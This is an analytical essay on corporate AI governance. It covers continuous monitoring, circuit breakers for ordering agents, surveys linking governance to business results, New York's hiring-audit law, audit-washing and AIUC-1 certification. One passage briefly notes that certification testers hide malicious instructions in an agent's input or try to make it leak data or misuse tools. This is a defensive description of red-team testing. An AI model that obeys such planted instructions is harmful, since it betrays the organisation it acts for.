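Singh described to Fiddler AI a three-step process for continuous oversight. The organisation agrees what to measure, gathers evidence from its software and business processes, and keeps checking that evidence while the system is being developed and used. If the system goes "out of alignment" with what the organisation agreed, the software flags it.

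Perkins Coie, a US law firm, reported similar advice from a panel at a 2026 summit of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. The panel recommended tracking model versions, benchmarking behaviour and specifying what should trigger a reassessment. It warned that documentation can go out of date within months, and that a new prompt, data source or threshold can change a system's outputs.

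For the retailer, sensible triggers might be a new version from the supplier, a first recruitment drive in another city, a cluster of complaints, or an impact ratio below 0.8 across at least 200 applicants. The minimum number matters because if the retailer checked only 20 women and 20 men each month, the ratio would vary widely by chance, and staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

Some failures take much longer to appear. The retailer knows at once whom the tool selected, but it never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The hospital may hear of a missed cancer only when the patient comes back with symptoms. Monitoring therefore tends to detect changes in outcomes sooner than changes in performance, and Singh considers performance the main thing to monitor in the cancer detector. The hospital could shorten the delay by asking radiologists to re-read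 a sample of the scans the software cleared.

A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. In Singh's three steps, the software flags a problem, but people have to stop the system. The retailer should decide beforehand who may suspend the hiring tool, how recruiters will choose candidates in the meantime, and who may switch it on again. Otherwise, the person who sees the warning may spend a week looking for someone with the authority to respond while the tool keeps rejecting applicants.

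### Agents, records and circuit breakers

AI agents leave much less time to respond to mistakes. Suppose the retailer has one agent that forecasts demand and another that orders stock. If the first mistakes a data error for a surge in demand, the second could order 10,000 winter coats before anyone can respond. In her article on Davos in January 2026, Singh proposed that organisations build accountability into agent systems "from day one".

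Singh recommends that every agent have a named human owner, so a particular buyer would answer for the ordering agent. She also wants records that trace each decision back through the agents involved, which would link the coats to the forecast and then to the faulty data. She distinguishes this from explaining a single model's output. Her "circuit breakers" would interrupt agents when their interactions go wrong, for instance when orders pass $50,000 in an hour. Runtime governance would continue such checks for as long as the agents operate. Staff would need what she calls decision literacy, which means knowing when to delegate to an AI system, when to step in and how to challenge its output.

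Singh leaves the difficult settings to the organisation, including when a circuit breaker should trip and who may reset it. Giving each agent its own owner also works poorly in the coat order example. The ordering agent followed the forecast, so its owner can blame the forecasting agent's owner, who can reply that the forecasting agent didn't place the order. Singh herself asks who is accountable when several agents share a decision. In addition to the owners of individual agents, the retailer would need one person accountable for the whole process.

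Her proposals also mix recording an action with preventing it. A log would help the retailer find the faulty data the next morning, by which time the supplier may have shipped the coats. A circuit breaker that counts completed orders would limit the loss but let the first orders through. To prevent a bad order, software has to hold each order until it passes a check, and the agent must have no other way to reach the supplier. The check will sometimes stop a good order too, leaving the shops short of stock.

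Credo AI's product records more than it blocks, since the flags Singh described do not stop anything by themselves. The company plans to add enforcement through network gateways, which could hold an order before it leaves the retailer. Until then, a retailer that wants to block large orders would do better to set a spending limit in its purchasing system.

A spending limit works because software can check each order against it. Fairness limits are harder to enforce this way because an impact ratio is calculated from many decisions, so software can't check a single rejection against a limit of 0.8. A runtime check could pause the hiring tool once the ratio fell too low, but by then the retailer might already have turned away the women whose rejections lowered it. To prevent that, the retailer would have to hold back a batch of decisions and check them together before telling any applicants.

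## Why companies would adopt it, and whether it improves results

Checking applicants in batches would slow the retailer's hiring, and the audit, the software and the staff who run the checks all cost money. Singh relies on customers and legislators to make companies accept the delay and expense. She expects customers to prefer companies they trust, and she wants legislators to make companies disclose how their systems behave.

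### The commercial case

Singh told McKinsey that companies that adopt governance "just to check boxes" will not win with AI. She said those that use it to build trust can "land customers faster and retain them longer", but gave no figures for either. In the Masters of Scale interview, she went further, saying that companies that treat governance as an afterthought "have honestly already lost".

Her claim is plausible for a company that sells AI to other businesses. A hospital choosing between two chatbots may ask both suppliers for test results, and a supplier that has them ready will probably get through purchasing sooner. In her 2023 Senate statement, Singh said Credo AI's "AI Trust Reports", which describe a product's risks and the controls on it, help start-ups market themselves in this way.

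By contrast, few of the retailer's customers will ever hear how it chooses its shop managers. The rejected applicants care a great deal, but they have little commercial power over the company. Singh argues that bias costs the company money too. In her 2022 testimony, she describes a system, trained mainly on men's CVs, that marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and so missed talented people. Missing them is a real loss to the employer, though it may never notice.

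Singh's experience selling governance software also counts against the claim. She told Masters of Scale that companies often resist because governance isn't a priority for them and no regulation requires it. If trust brought in customers as reliably as she suggests, more of those companies would presumably have wanted governance without a law.

### What the surveys measured

In her testimony, Singh supported the commercial claim with a survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron and Steven Mills had published it that month as *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible* (2022). They surveyed 1,093 executives at organisations with annual revenues of at least $100 million. Of the "leaders", those with the most mature responsible AI programmes, 41% said these efforts had already brought measurable business benefits,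 compared with 14% of the others, a difference Singh quoted as "nearly three times".

The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the systems most companies use now. Its question also favoured the leaders, because it asked about benefits from an organisation's own responsible AI efforts, and an organisation that has made hardly any can't have benefited from them.

A 2026 survey of the credit industry produced almost the same ratio. TechInformed's *Credit firms with more AI governance report higher impact* describes the survey by the Global Institute of Credit Professionals (GICP), a professional body owned by the training company Fitch Learning. GICP counted how many governance practices each organisation had, covering accountability, oversight and checks on models. Among organisations with eight or nine practices, 67% reported that AI had a high impact, compared with 23% of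 those with none or one.

TechInformed does not give the total sample or the size of these two groups. Some other groups were tiny. For example, 66% of organisations that used AI in 50% to 75% of their workflows reported a high impact, but that group had only six respondents, so the figure presumably represents four people. GICP advised caution about that result. Respondents also rated the impact themselves, and a lender can rate the impact of AI highly without making fewer bad loans.

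A gap like this could appear even in a large sample if governance had no effect. Suppose 100 large and 100 small lenders answer the survey. The large ones have bigger technology budgets, so they are more likely both to have mature governance and to get results from AI.

| Lenders reporting high impact | Mature governance | Little governance |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
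| Small | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 66 of 100 (66%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

In this invented example, governance makes no difference to lenders of either size, yet the totals nearly match GICP's. Size is only one possible explanation. GICP also found that high-impact organisations had made about 2.6 changes to jobs and workflows on average, against just over one at low-impact organisations, and those changes may have produced the results. Good results could also lead to more governance, because a lender whose AI already makes money has more systems to govern and more money to spend on governing them. And if the same executive answers the questions about governance and results, an enthusiastic one may rate both too highly.

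Consultancies that sell governance advice have published similar findings. In Grant Thornton's *Banking insights 2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), half of the 950 business executives surveyed said governance and compliance barriers contributed to disappointing results from AI. Grant Thornton takes this as a sign of too little governance, but some executives might have given the same answer because they thought there was too much, for example after waiting months for a review board.

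ABF Journal reported, under a heading about strong governance, that 58% of companies with fully integrated AI had seen revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still running pilots. These figures compare companies by their stage of AI adoption rather than the quality of their governance, and a pilot has had little chance to earn anything. The Grant Thornton executive quoted in the article said only that governance was "correlated" with better outcomes. Deloitte's *Banking on trust* goes further, claiming an average 10% "revenue growth uplift" from a 10-point rise in a bank's score on its governance index. That wording implies that better governance causes the growth, but the banks with higher scores may differ in many other ways.

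Singh's case also needs evidence about the tools themselves. To find out what the software adds, a bank could introduce it in half its divisions, chosen at random, while the others ran the same checks by hand. After a year or two, the bank could compare the two groups' incidents, approval times and revenue. Until someone runs such a test, the surveys fit Singh's commercial claim but give little reason to believe it.

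### Singh's views on regulation

Singh has never relied on the market alone, and at a 2022 hearing she asked Congress to make organisations disclose how they buy, develop and use AI. She wrote that many were reluctant to share test results because they did not know how theirs compared with competitors' or whether outsiders would think them good. If everyone had to publish, typical results would become visible, benchmarks could follow, and legislators could eventually enforce them. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology transcript shows that Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, speaking at the same hearing, called prescriptive regulation premature and preferred voluntary frameworks such as NIST's.

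By November 2023 Singh was asking for more, and in the Senate statement she wanted companies to report their evaluations and the percentage they invested in AI safety and governance. She proposed "sandboxes" where companies could test their systems against new rules without immediate risk of penalties. She also saw value in an independent federal agency or a cabinet-level post with authority to regulate AI. A year later she told Masters of Scale that "voluntary commitments don't work" and that regulators should be free to issue imperfect rules and revise them, as software companies do with their products.

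In January 2026 Singh criticised what she calls the "peanut butter approach", in which regulators spread identical requirements over every use of AI. She wrote that this creates compliance work without dealing with the actual risks. She wants common principles, such as transparency and fairness, with specific rules for each sector.

The two positions are compatible. Singh had already rejected one-size-fits-all rules in her 2022 testimony, and a duty to publish can apply to every organization even if what they publish differs. A law could require the retailer to publish selection rates and the hospital to publish the share of cancers its detector misses.

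A benchmark within a sector requires companies with similar systems to publish the same measure, but Singh also wanted companies to have a say in choosing their metrics. If ten retailers each publish a different fairness metric, nobody can compare their results. In her 2026 article, Singh asks for "real measurement guidance", which would help, but doesn't say who should write it. She also doesn't repeat her call for mandatory disclosure, and advises organisations to help shape the rules. Credo AI also has an interest in specific rules, since companies that face many of them have more need of software to keep track.

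### Local Law 144 in practice

New York City's hiring law comes close to what Singh asked for in 2022. It requires employers to make public disclosures based on a yearly audit, using the same basic measure. In the Masters of Scale interview, Singh cited the law as a reason for fairness audits.

The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer must publish the date of its latest audit and the date it started using the tool. It must also publish the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's selection or scoring rate and impact ratio, and the number of people the auditor could not assign to a group. The employer must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

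Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools. The city's rules also cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. If the retailer decided that the score was one of several factors with equal weight, it would not have to publish anything. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has a tool the rules don't cover, or is ignoring the rules.

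Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that good, but employers with worse results could also have decided that the law did not apply to them. That possibility undermines Singh's case for using disclosures to develop benchmarks. If only employers with good results publish, the benchmark will reflect only their results, and a legislator who reads the reports may conclude that biased hiring tools are rare.

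In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two, which is unsurprising because applicants who never receive a notice have little reason to suspect that software was involved. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, three quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

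Singh could fairly reply that she also asked for an agency with the power and resources to enforce the rules, and that without the law there might have been no public audits. But a duty to disclose needs more than a form and a deadline. Legislators could close the largest gap by requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses a hiring tool and, if so, why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply. Employers that said nothing would then be violating the law.

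### Delays in Colorado and Europe

Lawmakers have delayed two larger laws that Credo AI's customers were preparing for. Colorado postponed its 2024 AI act from February to June 2026, then repealed it in May 2026. A narrower law on automated decisions replaces it from 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on notices, explanations and human review, and drops the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments that the Unified Control Framework had matched to controls.

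The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, 16 months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those products would include many medical devices, such as the cancer detector.

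A company that bought governance software only to meet these deadlines bought it earlier than it needed to. Singh might say that this is a risk of treating governance only as compliance, but the delays also weaken one of the best reasons she could give a reluctant buyer. Older laws still apply in the meantime. TechInformed notes that a US lender that refuses credit must give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered, whether or not it used AI.

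### Who chooses the tests

Under either pressure, somebody has to judge whether the governance is good, and the company being judged usually makes most of the choices. The retailer picks the software, decides which tests to run and sets the thresholds that the law leaves open. It also pays the vendor, which wants the contract renewed and might lose the customer to a more lenient competitor if it insisted on a stricter threshold. This can lower standards even if everyone is honest, and Credo AI is in the same position as its rivals.

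Scholars call one likely result "audit-washing". Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), warn that a weak or badly defined audit can reassure the public about a harmful system and excuse the company from fixing it. In a well-known case from January 2021, HireVue, which sells job assessments, announced that an outside audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The audit had looked at only one kind of assessment, for people early in their careers, and Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected that the company was presenting it as a much broader endorsement.

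New York's rules bar auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier, but they let the employer or supplier choose and pay the auditor. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of these audits for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that the law had defined both the tools and the independent auditor too loosely, leaving auditors, suppliers and employers to settle between them what the law meant in practice.

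The best reply to concerns about audit-washing is that internal records make outside audits possible. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Internal auditors can examine a system before release, including data and design decisions that outsiders never see, and their documents can later support an external review. If the retailer kept no record of which version of its hiring tool scored which applicants, an inspector could not reconstruct what happened.

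Many organisations don't have such records yet. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Governance in Financial Services* reports that only 22% of the organisations it surveyed, and 21% of the financial firms, were very confident that they could give regulators, auditors or courts complete evidence from one place. This supports Singh's view that companies need better systems for keeping evidence. It gives less support to the claim that internal governance already makes companies accountable to outsiders. A record helps an inspector only if the company has to hand it over, and a company that fears a lawsuit may prefer not to write down that a test went badly. Disclosure rules and software are therefore less effective without each other, which is a reason to consider Singh's two pressures together.

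### AIUC-1 and outside audits

Credo AI announced its adoption of AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, on 22 September 2026. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which arc42's *AIUC-1* describes as a single small company running a commercial initiative. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

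According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, certification ends with two steps that Credo AI's ordinary process lacks. AIUC first tests the agent with realistic attacks, such as hiding malicious instructions in its input or trying to make it leak data or misuse its tools. An independent auditor then evaluates the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. If the retailer's ordering agent were certified this way, people outside the company would try to make it buy 10,000 coats and judge the result against criteria the retailer didn't write. Credo AI's software would organise the controls and evidence beforehand and keep them current between audits.

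A paper by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company on the website of the Financial Stability Board, an international body, distinguishes four checks on a system: assessment by the people who run it, challenge by an independent team within the firm, internal audit and, in some cases, outside assurance. Credo AI's platform can support the first three, but it can't provide outside assurance because the customer controls what goes into it.

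Buyers still have to read an AIUC-1 certificate carefully. It applies to particular agents, tools and model versions, so it wouldn't cover a new purchasing tool that the retailer connected the week after the audit. AIUC repeats its tests each quarter, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Documents alone can be enough to meet some of the safety and society controls.

AIUC also has its own interests, since it wrote the standard, runs the technical tests and gains when more companies want certificates. Its business includes insurance for AI agents, which gives it some reason to want honest tests, because insurers lose money when a certified agent fails. In October, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had partnered with AIUC on a certification covering the business risks of AI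 systems and agents. Accountants have long experience with professional rules on independence, although their clients pay them too.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked in November who audits the AI auditors. Schellman sells AI assurance, as the article discloses, and established firms like it could benefit from stricter entry requirements, but the question is still sensible. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) had already discussed the obstacles to a trustworthy market, including uneven quality, a shortage of skills and auditors' limited access to information about the systems they assess.

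### Verification and restraint

Emre Kazim makes a related case for outside checks in SiliconANGLE's *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026), a guest column published on 20 September. Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, a competitor of Credo AI that also sells bias audits for Local Law 144. Holistic AI's web page *Innovation and Integrity* (2025) advertises "compliance proof — on autopilot", so Kazim, like Singh, is recommending something his company sells.

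The column responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei proposed that AI developers give independent evaluators the same continuing access as employees, that leading developers in democracies agree on safety standards, and that governments seek international agreements on the most dangerous capabilities. Kazim supports the access but doubts how far the agreements can be relied on. He argues that verification, which requires companies to show more of what they do, can coexist with a market that rewards speed, while collective restraint works against companies' incentives because it requires them to do less.

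This fits Singh's commercial argument, since she also wants governance that lets companies keep moving fast. But New York's experience suggests that Kazim underestimates how strongly companies resist verification. The city asked employers only to publish an audit, and the investigators found published audits from fewer than one in twenty employers.

His main historical example also had something AI governance lacks, which is inspection by someone the inspected party didn't hire. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons, and each used its own satellites to check on the other. A closer equivalent for hiring tools would be for the city to assign each employer an auditor from an approved list and pay the auditor from a common levy on employers. Auditors would then no longer depend on the employers they audit for their next job.
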